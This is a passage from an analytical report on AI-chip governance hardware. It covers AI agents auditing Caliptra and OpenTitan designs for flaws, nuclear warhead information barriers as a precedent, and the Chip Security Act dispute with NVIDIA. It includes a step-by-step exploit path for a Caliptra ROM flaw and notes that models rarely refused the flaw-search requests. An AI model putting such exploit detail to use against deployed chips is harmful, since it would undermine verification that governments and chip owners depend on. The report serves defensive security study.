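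| OpenTitan, Earl Grey RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 5 | $146 |
| OpenPRoT, platform services | 7,800 | 11 | 10 | $60 |

The 27 confirmed findings cost about $15 each in computing. The agents also reproduced all five RTL flaws in simulation.

The other 37 confirmed findings came from repeated scans of the sixth target, Caliptra's main firmware, with three models. Maintainers confirmed all 24 findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10 of a sample of 12 from Gemini 4 Argon, and all 3 from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Single agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash without MJOLNIR's other stages were right 67% to 79% of the time and cost less than $5 per scan, compared with $180 for the full system.

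The total of 64 is higher than the number of separate flaws because the researchers counted a flaw again each time another scan of the main firmware found it. For instance, the 24 findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash cover about 16 separate flaws. Allowing for the overlaps the paper reports, the agents found at most about 54 separate flaws.

### What they missed

To measure how much MJOLNIR overlooks, MacDonald and colleagues scanned a March 2026 release of Caliptra's core firmware. It contained 34 known flaws that developers had fixed after the two Gemini models' training data ended, so the models should not have learned about them in training.

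| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws noticed in the first audit | 18 | 19 |
| Dismissed in review | 8 | 2 |
| Left in the final report | 10 | 17 |
| Found by the best single agent | 7 | 12 |

The two models noticed almost the same number of flaws, but Argon was much better at recognising which ones were real. It still missed half of the flaws. The 17 that Argon reported included every flaw Flash reported, so using both models would not have helped here. Among the flaws that developers had fixed without a public advisory, most of those that both models missed involved requirements in outside standards or conditions that must hold across a reset.

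Repeating a scan did help. Five scans of Caliptra's main firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash found 25 separate issues, and 16 of them appeared in only one scan, or about three per scan. If the developers had fixed all 25, an attacker who ran a sixth scan would probably have found two or three more.

The experts who checked the findings often disagreed. At least two Caliptra maintainers judged each of 56 findings from MJOLNIR and the systems it was compared with. Pairs of maintainers agreed only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance by the paper's measure. One maintainer rejected 32 of the 56 and another rejected 15, mainly because the first gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own. The researchers settled the 26 disputed findings themselves and judged 20 to be real flaws. Four of the five researchers did the work while at Google, which helps develop both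 Caliptra and OpenTitan. Leaving out the disputed findings does not change the 100% result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it reduces the evidence for that result to 18 findings.

The paper counts as a flaw any missing countermeasure that the project's threat model requires, even if an attacker would also need a laser or a second flaw to benefit. It also counts ways to make a root of trust stop working. Not all of the 64 findings would therefore let an attacker steal a key or bypass secure boot, and the paper does not state how many would.

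### Are the RTL flaws in chips already sold?

MacDonald and colleagues do not disclose whether the five Earl Grey flaws are in the chips Nuvoton sells. They are withholding the details while the projects prepare fixes.

The paper also does not identify which version of the RTL the agents scanned. OpenTitan's main development branch now contains Earl Grey 2, a successor that replaces flash with a newer type of memory. The paper mentions a flash controller, which suggests that the agents examined the original Earl Grey. But it cites OpenTitan's source code from October 2026, and developers could have introduced some of the flaws after finishing the production design.

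The maker can repair the three ROM_EXT flaws in existing chips, because ROM_EXT is in flash and accepts signed updates. If the RTL flaws are in Nuvoton's chips, the company can at best work around them in firmware.

### Caliptra's vulnerabilities in 2026

Caliptra's developers disclosed five vulnerabilities between June and August 2026, two of which affect the boot ROM:

| Vulnerability | What went wrong | Can an update repair existing chips? |
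|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | Caliptra could accept unverified firmware for the control unit | Yes |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Someone could alter part of an encrypted message unnoticed | Yes |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Commands with unchecked addresses could stop the chip from working | Yes |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Caliptra could run altered firmware and attest to the original | No, the flaw is in the ROM |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Permission to debug a chip was not tied to that one chip | Only partly |

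The first flaw has the highest severity score, 7.2 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) credits Nvidia's offensive security team with finding it. The code misinterpreted a function's result, and firmware versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fix this.

The second vulnerability affects a common form of encryption that adds a tag to reveal tampering. Under certain conditions, Caliptra computed the tag without the first part of the message, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026). An early prototype of MJOLNIR found the third vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* says that it could disable the chip, and that whether it could do more depends on how the company has integrated Caliptra.

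CVE-2026-11835 would be the most worrying in a governance block. When Caliptra restarts to install an update, its ROM checks the new firmware in memory outside Caliptra and then copies it inside. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could exploit the gap between the two steps:

1. The attacker, who already controls the firmware of the chip's manufacturer control unit, gives the ROM an address in memory that the attacker can change.
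2. The ROM fails to check that this is the permitted address. It finds genuine firmware there and accepts the signature.
3. The attacker replaces the firmware before the ROM copies it.
4. Caliptra runs the altered firmware but continues to report the hash of the genuine one.

A remote inspector would see a valid signature and an approved hash. The attack requires control over another part of the chip. CVE-2026-5818 might have provided that control, since Caliptra's 2.1.0 release had both flaws. Nobody is publicly known to have combined them.

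Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists ROM version 2.1.2 as unaffected, but that version helps only companies that have not yet made their chips. Any chip with ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 that runs Caliptra in subsystem mode keeps the flaw. The public cannot tell how many such chips exist, if any, because companies have not announced which products contain these versions.

The other ROM flaw is milder. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), it matters only among chips that share the same authority for unlocking debug access, and an attacker still cannot reuse an old permission.

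The ROM had other mistakes besides these two. At least 10 of the 34 known flaws in MacDonald and colleagues' test affected ROM code, judging by their descriptions, and most had no public advisory. In one case, the ROM did not lock the keys underlying the device's identity, so they could be overwritten. An auditor who relied on published advisories would miss flaws that have none, so auditors should compare the chip's ROM version with the project's full history of changes.

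### Lessons from hardware hacking competitions

Competitions offer a way to compare search methods on flaws whose locations the organisers already know. In Hack@DAC, which began in 2018, organisers plant flaws in a chip design and give the contestants its RTL, specification and security goals. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, describe their work on deliberately weakened versions of OpenTitan at three contests in 2024 and 2025. They used five methods:

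| Method | Example of a planted flaw it found |
|---|---|
| Running tests in simulation | Debug functions stayed available in the PROD state |
| Mathematical proof | Software could read the key of a keyed-hash circuit |
| Automatic checks for suspicious code | The power manager skipped an integrity check on the boot ROM |
| A language model, GPT-4o | A fixed setting disabled part of AES's protection against side channels |
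| Random inputs, steered towards untested states | The random number generator's health test could not report failures |

Paria and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough. Ordinary tests mostly confirm that a circuit works when used as intended, but many security flaws appear only after an error or an unauthorised request. They also advise treating every automatic warning as a suspicion until a simulation or proof confirms it.

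Earlier AI systems show why reported flaws need to be confirmed. *MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) ran several agents on a competition chip based on OpenTitan. Of their 51 reports, 19 were real vulnerabilities, 14 were useful warnings and 18 were false. *ATLAS* (Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write security rules for a chip and a proof program to search for violations. It detected 39 of 48 weaknesses in three competition designs and wrote correct rules for 33 of them.

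Planted flaws are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Contestants know there is something to find, and MacDonald and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models found planted flaws by comparing designs instead of reasoning about security. Inspectors could likewise compare a company's modified copy of Caliptra with the public release, but this would not help them find a mistake in the release itself.

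### Before and after manufacture

Publishing a design helps defenders most before manufacture, because nobody can fully repair a finished chip. In *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) speed up one kind of early test, a simulation that tracks where secret data can travel. This tracking normally made simulations of the processor cores they tested, including Ibex, about 35 times slower. Their method reduced the slowdown to 1.8 times.

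Three projects already use MJOLNIR to check proposed code changes before they reach a chip. It examined more than 800 changes in four months.

After a chip is manufactured, a newly found flaw in its circuit or ROM benefits attackers most. Defenders can still fix the flaw in the next chip or work around it in firmware, and inspectors can stop trusting reports from the affected chips.

Progress in AI strengthens the timing argument. OpenTitan's partners froze Earl Grey's RTL in June 2023. By November 2026, anyone could pay about $146 to have agents search it, using a model that did not exist at the time of the freeze. Defenders cannot change a circuit after the freeze, but attackers can search it again with every new model for as long as the chip is in use. Commercial models' safeguards would not reliably stop them, since the models refused a request only 11 times in MacDonald and colleagues'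 34 scans.

A company with a secret design can run the same agents before manufacture, and MacDonald and colleagues suggest running models on the company's own computers if it cannot share the code. Publishing the design adds searches by people with other models, prompts and ideas about what could go wrong. For a governance block, it also lets each government run its own search instead of trusting the maker's results.

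AI agents will be able to search Earl Grey 2's design for flaws before the chip is manufactured. lowRISC expects to develop it in public until mid-2027, according to *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026). The organisation cites attackers' use of AI as a reason to add CHERI, a hardware feature that restricts which memory each piece of code can reach. lowRISC intends the chip to replace Earl Grey but expects both to remain in use for some time, so any permanent flaws in the original would still affect devices in use.

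### One flaw in every copy

Caliptra requires companies to adopt its code unmodified, so a review of the code applies to every company's chips, and so does an attack on it. Likewise, if rival states put the same governance block in all their AI chips, a single flaw could let either state's chips operate outside the agreement.

AI search could also give an advantage to a government with a stronger unreleased model, which might find a flaw first and keep it for its own use. Governments would probably need to agree that they all receive reports of flaws at the same time, whereas some OpenTitan members get advance notice.

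Using two different designs reduces the danger only if they check each other. Suppose each design has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that lets its owner evade the rule, and that the flaws are independent:

| Arrangement | At least one state can evade the rule | Both states can |
|---|---|---|
| One design shared by both states | 20% | 20% |
| A different design in each state | 36% | 4% |
| Both designs on every AI card, with matching reports required | 4% | 4% |

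If each state used its own design, a total failure would be less likely, but there would be two designs that could fail. Putting both designs on every card is much safer because an owner would have to defeat both, but it would cost more and reviewers would have to divide their time between them.

Real designs are unlikely to be completely independent, since engineers copy good parts and may misunderstand a specification in the same way. Caliptra contains a considerable amount of OpenTitan's design, according to lowRISC as quoted in a Hacker News comment. States that wanted to use the two designs as checks on each other would first have to find out which circuits they share.

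### Reducing the risk of permanent flaws

Makers can delay mass production until people have tested a small batch. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) planned a run of engineering samples before volume production, and the developers changed the design between the two. andreaskurth's release notes, *Earlgrey PROD M2*, list smaller circuits, the removal of one layer of memory scrambling and a new option for enabling debug access on development chips. Security hardening continued afterwards. Developers of a governance block could follow the same schedule and have AI agents search the design for flaws before each stage.

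Additional reviewers are most useful during this period. In an online discussion of Google's announcement that OpenTitan had entered production, a former lowRISC engineer recalled that academics' work on the public design could improve the first generation of chips. AI agents do not replace human reviewers or physical testing. MJOLNIR can report that a countermeasure against lasers is missing, but it cannot measure whether an existing one works. lowRISC's chief executive, Javier Orensanz Martinez, likewise argues in the announcement of lowRISC's partnership with Fraunhofer AISEC that transparency reaches its full potential only with independent testing.

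If a serious flaw still reaches finished chips, a replaceable governance module would limit the cost, because governments could require data centres to swap a small chip instead of discarding a whole accelerator. But as with Earl Grey, the accelerator would need a built-in circuit that blocks large jobs when the module is missing. That circuit would be permanent, so designers should keep it as small as possible.

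Keeping a design secret is becoming a weaker alternative to publishing it. MacDonald and colleagues cite several systems in which language models analyse the firmware of consumer devices without its source code. With an unpublished circuit, an attacker would have to photograph the chip's layers and reconstruct the netlist before an agent could search it. SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge*, held in July 2026, invited teams to build agents that attack and reverse-engineer chip designs from RTL down to the physical level.

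The evidence is stronger for firmware than for reconstructed circuits, since a contest shows that people are interested in a problem, not how well they can solve it. But an attacker has to reconstruct the circuit only once and can then search the netlist with each new model. In Anderson's terms, this reduces λ, the factor by which secrecy slows an attacker. A smuggler may still find the reconstruction too expensive, but a government trying to remove a limit from thousands of its own AI chips probably would not.

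## Electronics that rival states had to trust: nuclear warhead inspection

The closest precedent for a governance block is a device for inspecting nuclear warheads. If a treaty required a country to dismantle some of its warheads, inspectors from a rival country would want proof that a sealed container held a real weapon. They could measure the gamma rays and neutrons it emitted, but the measurements would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the weapon's plutonium or uranium, which nuclear states keep secret.

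Since the early 1990s, engineers have tried to solve this problem with an information barrier, a measuring system that keeps the data inside and shows only whether the item passes or fails. Kütt and Glaser concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated one that satisfied both sides. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics.

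### Why reassuring one side alarms the other

The country that owns the warhead, known as the host, has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that its result is true. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication.

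Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns of subtle leaks, such as a short measuring time that would reveal to inspectors that the radiation source was strong. The inspectors' main fear is a hidden switch that lets the device work correctly in tests but give false results in real inspections. Tolk points out that performance tests will not find such a switch. Geelhood (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authentication*, concludes that authentication requires complete openness about the hardware and software.

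Measures that satisfy one side tend to worry the other. Thick shielding and a single green light protect the host's secrets, but they would also hide cheating. If the inspectors examine the device last, the host may suspect them of planting a transmitter. If the host examines it last, the inspectors may suspect a switch. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the inspectors cannot take it home for testing, because it might still contain data from the measurement.

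American officials showed such equipment to Russian visitors in the early 2000s. In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Glaser recalls one Russian commenting that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes an American demonstration at which the Russian delegation chose a sample for a second measurement and later looked at the equipment up close. These steps gave the Russians more evidence than a green light alone, but could not rule out a hidden switch.

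A governance block on an AI chip would have to meet the same two demands. The chip's owner would want to be sure that the block did not leak the owner's models or data, and other governments would want to be sure that its reports were true.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from weapons. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's side of the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the partners considered every measurement method they could find. Each one could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

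They therefore agreed to check a few "attributes" against public thresholds. For plutonium, the device would check that the metal was present, that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum, and that it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does. The host country had to manufacture the device, which ruled out the IAEA's normal ways of authenticating equipment. Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

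A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov built AVNG, a prototype inspection device. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how its designers tried to rule out a hidden switch. In open mode, with an unclassified sample, the device displayed all its data. In secure mode, it showed only red and green lights. Inspectors could trust the secure mode only if the device worked the same way in both modes, so the designers used two computers. The control computer knew which mode was on, and the measurement computer did not. Data could travel only from the measurement computer to the control computer.

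This removes the most obvious trigger for cheating, but a rigged measurement computer could still respond to a signal in the radiation itself, such as one from a small extra source the host had hidden nearby. Inspectors would also have to check the control computer, because it does have access to the mode.

When the Russians demonstrated AVNG in June 2009, the American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area. They followed the tests by telephone and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was new, they handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. A remote verifier sends a root of trust a fresh random number for the same reason. In both cases, a correct response proves that it is recent, but not that the hardware works as claimed.

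By then the Trilateral Initiative was long over. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea blames its end on the new Bush and Putin administrations and quotes the partners' conclusion that no technical problem stood in the way of IAEA verification. That conclusion was too optimistic about authentication. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) write that nobody had yet successfully authenticated any information barrier.

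### TRIS, an early relative of the root of trust

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, took a different approach with its Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). TRIS compares an item's gamma rays with a template measured from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This takes minutes instead of hours and works with simpler detectors, but the device has to store the template, which is secret.

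Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe several features that also appear in modern security chips:

- A "red" processor handles the secret data and a "black" one communicates with the operator. They exchange light signals through pinholes in a steel plate, and during measurements they can send only numbered messages from a fixed list.
- The inspector types in a number, and each processor uses it to compute a keyed hash of its firmware. The inspector compares the result with one from an identical device whose firmware is known to be correct.
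- Both countries contribute random numbers to the key that signs the template. The secret half of the key disappears when the power goes off.
- A scanner checks the steel case for holes and identifies it by the random crystal pattern in its welds.

The firmware check has the same weakness as attestation, because an altered processor could return the correct hash and then run different code. TRIS used commercial processor cards, so an inspector would have struggled to rule this out.

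### Publishing the schematics

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007, in the first such project to pair a nuclear state with a non-nuclear one. According to their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, the device checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds a threshold. The partners tested it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis and tested the device again in 2014.

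They also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to learn which version was easier to authenticate. Assembly code is harder to read, but it corresponds almost directly to the processor's instructions, so inspectors don't have to trust a compiler.

The partners published the schematics and software, but the processor was a commercial microcontroller whose internal circuit they had no right to publish. They call the device a research tool that would be challenging to use in real inspections. One reason emerged in a 2010 exercise in which Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts would not explain how the warhead container was made and gave little information about the building, so the inspectors could not tell whether someone might fool a radiation detector from outside. A governance block would have the same problem if the surrounding chip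 fed it false data.

Researchers at Princeton University then built the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) from parts that cost $700. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser) describes a test of the device on a cobalt-60 source, alone and with a little caesium-137 beside it. The IBX reliably distinguished the two cases in 50 one-minute measurements of each. Its software was open source, but it ran Linux on a commercial circuit board called the Red Pitaya, whose processor and circuit were proprietary. An inspector could read the few lines of code that compared the spectra, but could not examine all the hardware and software that code depended on.

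### The 6502 prototype

For their next device, IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. They argue that such a slow, simple processor leaves very little room for hidden functions, and that its designers in the 1970s could hardly have added a backdoor to defeat warhead inspections that nobody had planned yet.

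The original design files are not available, but hobbyists have reconstructed the complete circuit from photographs of the chip. Others have built a working copy from individual transistors. Inspectors therefore have a public reference showing every transistor, which they lack for Nuvoton's OpenTitan chip.

IBX II uses a standard detector, in which each gamma ray produces an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. A new expansion card converts the pulses to numbers, and the 6502 sorts them into 256 channels. Welding rods containing thorium surround the detector and produce a peak at a known energy, which the program uses to calibrate the scale. It then combines the channels into 12 broad energy bins and compares them with the template:

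χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

*M*ᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in bin *i*, *T*ᵢ is the number in the template, and the program sums the results over all 12 bins. If the template has 20,000 counts in a bin and the device measures 20,200, that bin adds 2 to the total. If it measures 21,000, the bin adds 50. Small random differences therefore have little effect, but a real difference in even one bin can push the total over the limit.

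Each measurement stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate. Measuring a more radioactive warhead would take less time, so the duration reveals information about the warhead, which is the leak Tolk warned about. Glaser and colleagues later suggested making the device wait a fixed time before showing the result.

Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times and the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added another 150 times. A χ² limit of 100 clearly separated the two sets. They appear to have made the template from the same 150 cobalt measurements, which would have slightly improved the match. More importantly, nobody was trying to fool the device, and real warheads of one type differ in age and manufacture. The test shows that a 1 MHz processor can do the calculation, but not that the device could catch someone determined to cheat.

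The argument from age applies to the 6502's design, but a company still makes the chip, and a host could produce a counterfeit that fits the same socket. Kütt and Glaser planned to study ways of checking the circuit with X-rays or confirming the chip's age. Inspectors would also have to check the computer's memory and the parts on the new expansion cards, including a ready-made high-voltage module. Checking these parts would still be much easier than checking a modern computer.

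### What researchers have built since

In 2020 Glaser and colleagues proposed storing the template on a punched card instead of in electronic memory. The card holds the 12 counts and random padding, and the device displays a hash of the whole card. If the host swapped the card later, the hash would change. The padding prevents inspectors from recovering the counts by hashing likely values until one set matches. The host can also lay a mask over the card to reveal a few of the holes, for instance to show that the calibration peak is present.

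The researchers tested the method on data from a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. All 100 measurements passed, even with a stricter χ² limit of 30. This is good evidence that the device would rarely reject a genuine item, but the test included no fake items.

Sandia's third-generation TRIS turns the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*). In a separate design proposed at Sandia, the host would supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspectors would supply its firmware (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*). Each side would also bring its own unit for displaying the result. The host would then control the physical paths through which data could leak, and the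 inspectors would control the calculation, although a hardware Trojan could still alter the result.

Another approach avoids collecting the secret at all. Marleau (2025), the final report on Sandia's COGNIZANT project, describes detectors that compare two items directly. The items stand on opposite sides of a detector inside a patterned mask. Wherever the mask blocks radiation from one item, it lets through radiation from the matching part of the other. If the items are identical, the total count stays the same as the mask turns. The electronics can then be a simple counter with an upper and a lower alarm.

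In August 2025 Marleau's team tested two such detectors at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. They used assemblies that resemble warheads but contain no high explosives, and demonstrated both a match and a mismatch. Small fluctuations could still reveal details of a weapon over many measurements, so the team's procedure lets inspectors see only whether an alarm has gone off, not the counts.

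### Methods that governance blocks could borrow

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that lets both countries gain confidence in the same device. The countries design it together, and the host builds and certifies several copies. The inspectors then pick one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The host never has to let the inspectors touch the copy that will measure the warhead, and the host cannot know in advance which copy that will be.

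Suppose the host builds ten copies and rigs some of them, and the inspectors use one and take three home. If their laboratory can recognise a rigged copy, the chances are:

| Copies rigged | Inspectors use a rigged copy and find nothing | Laboratory finds a rigged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

The host's best strategy is to rig two copies, which succeeds about one time in eight and gets the host caught more than half the time. The method would suit governance blocks well, because a country would have to rig a large number of AI chips to gain much from cheating. But it depends on guarding the chosen copies between selection and use, and MacArthur and colleagues admit that how to carry out random selection in practice is poorly understood.

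Joint design should also work for AI chips, especially if each country's chips come under the same rules. MacArthur and colleagues note that a host has less reason to exploit its position when it will soon be the inspector. Either country can also veto the design. An export licence would lack this balance because only the buyer's chips would carry the block.

Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary cannot know which ones to alter, and stocking enough from one batch for the whole inspection programme. States could do this with programmable chips for a separate governance module, but not with a block inside an AI accelerator, because the manufacturer would know what the block was for. For that block, they could still reuse a design frozen before negotiations began, such as Earl Grey's. An older design is less likely to contain a backdoor aimed at the agreement, but attackers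 have had more time to search it for flaws.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Size is the most obvious difference. The full Caliptra 2.1 subsystem has about 1.6 million logic gates, each made of several transistors. The gates alone outnumber the 6502's transistors by nearly 400 to 1, so nobody could check the whole subsystem by eye. A governance block could follow Marleau's example and keep the circuit that counts operations very small, so that inspectors could examine all of it, but the block would still need cryptography to sign the count.

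A root of trust signs its reports with a secret key that it must store for years and hide from the chip's owner. By contrast, MacArthur and colleagues want an information barrier to contain nothing sensitive when it is switched off, and TRIS loses its signing key when it loses power. Inspectors may want to see everything in the root of trust, but seeing the key would let them forge its reports.

The inspected party also has far more opportunity to attack a governance block than to attack an information barrier, because an AI chip runs for years in that party's data centre. An information barrier runs for a few minutes under an agreed procedure, and the two countries can keep the spare copies under joint seal.

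AI chips would be easier to inspect in one respect. Tolk rules out random selection once a device has measured a real warhead, because the device might reveal what it measured. An AI chip's working memory loses the owner's models and data when the power goes off. If the agreement required designers to keep such data out of permanent storage, inspectors could take used chips to their own laboratories and look for alterations made after delivery.

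## The dispute over hidden controls in AI chips sold to China

China had no part in American plans to track AI chips, whereas nuclear inspection equipment grew out of talks between the countries that would use it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited those plans and demanded that NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, explain whether a chip it sold in China could already be tracked or switched off from abroad. NVIDIA answered that its chips contain no such function. Nobody outside the company could verify this, because NVIDIA does not publish the design.

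### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China but has little way of knowing where chips go after they reach a buyer in a third country. The Chip Security Act is meant to address this through tracking. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill introduced in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation. The original text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), also presents tracking as a way to relax controls, since sellers could send larger shipments to friendly countries with less delay.

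The bill does not call for a hidden circuit. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 even counts periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who wants stricter rules, compares that version with the original:

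| Duty of the Commerce Department | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Make companies report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Must | May |

Rehman objects that a company expecting a "periodic" audit could hide smuggled chips beforehand. She also regrets that the bill permits, but does not require, Commerce to keep a register of exported chips, which could later help verify a treaty.

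None of the provisions she quotes calls for a way to shut chips down, although Commerce could consider other functions when it assesses stronger mechanisms. The provisions also don't require anyone to publish the mechanism or let the importing country examine it, so a foreign buyer would have to take the American government's and the chip maker's word that a location check did nothing else.

### The summons

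The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to fit within US export limits. Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator said, in TRT World's translation, that it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the company had to explain itself and hand over supporting material.

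The first reason was accurate, but a bill that Congress had not passed is not evidence about chips already on sale. The regulator named no experts to support the second reason and does not appear to have published any technical findings since. Its suspicion was still reasonable for a government to have. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said that summoning a company over security concerns follows international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). The United States has itself restricted network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei without publishing proof of a backdoor. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips, so security may not have been its only motive.

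NVIDIA immediately denied the allegation. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported. A few days later the company published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA aimed the statement at Washington as much as Beijing. The company argues that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and would destroy trust in American technology. It accepts software that helps customers monitor their chips, provided they know about it and agree to it.

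### The Clipper chip as a precedent

NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the authorities had access to a copy of its key. Each message had to carry a field from which the government could recover the message's key, and a receiving chip would not decrypt a message without a valid field. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that the receiving chip checked the field with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could therefore try random fields until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts and less than an hour. Two users could then use the government-approved chip for calls that the government could not decrypt.

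The Clipper chip supports NVIDIA's warning that mandatory controls can fail. Blaze's method let users escape the chip's control, and a governance block might fail in the same way. The case is weaker evidence against a block whose design is public. Clipper's cipher was classified, so ordinary researchers could not review the whole system before the government adopted it. Clipper also gave access to only one government. In its statement, NVIDIA does not discuss a control with a public design that several governments would have to approve together, as in proposals such as FlexHEG. Its objection to a single point of failure would still apply, because a flaw would be in every chip.

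NVIDIA also has commercial reasons to oppose controls, which could cost it money and foreign customers. That doesn't make its technical argument wrong, and its denial may well be true. But NVIDIA could not have proved the denial to the regulator with documents alone. Chinese engineers could have taken an H20 apart, but they would have had no layout to compare it with.

Even a complete inspection would not have ruled out a shutdown function being added later. NVIDIA signs the firmware its chips run, so the American government might add one through an update if it could compel the company to sign it. An owner could refuse to install updates, but would then miss security fixes. Caliptra's optional owner signature would let a Chinese owner refuse such an update, provided that the boot ROM enforced the signature requirement.

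### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

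The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. He said they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

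In July lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing condemned the step as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). At a hearing the same day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

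Congress had not passed the package by 4 December. If it becomes law that month and keeps the one-year deadline in the text that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. Another bill in the package would stop sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Any location checks on Blackwell chips would then mostly affect buyers in other countries, and Chinese buyers would encounter such checks mainly in the less powerful chips they could still buy.

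### NVIDIA's monitoring software

Four months after its denial, NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring fleets of its chips. It promised that the part customers install would be open source and repeated that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reported that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, based on the delay in the chip's communication with NVIDIA's servers.

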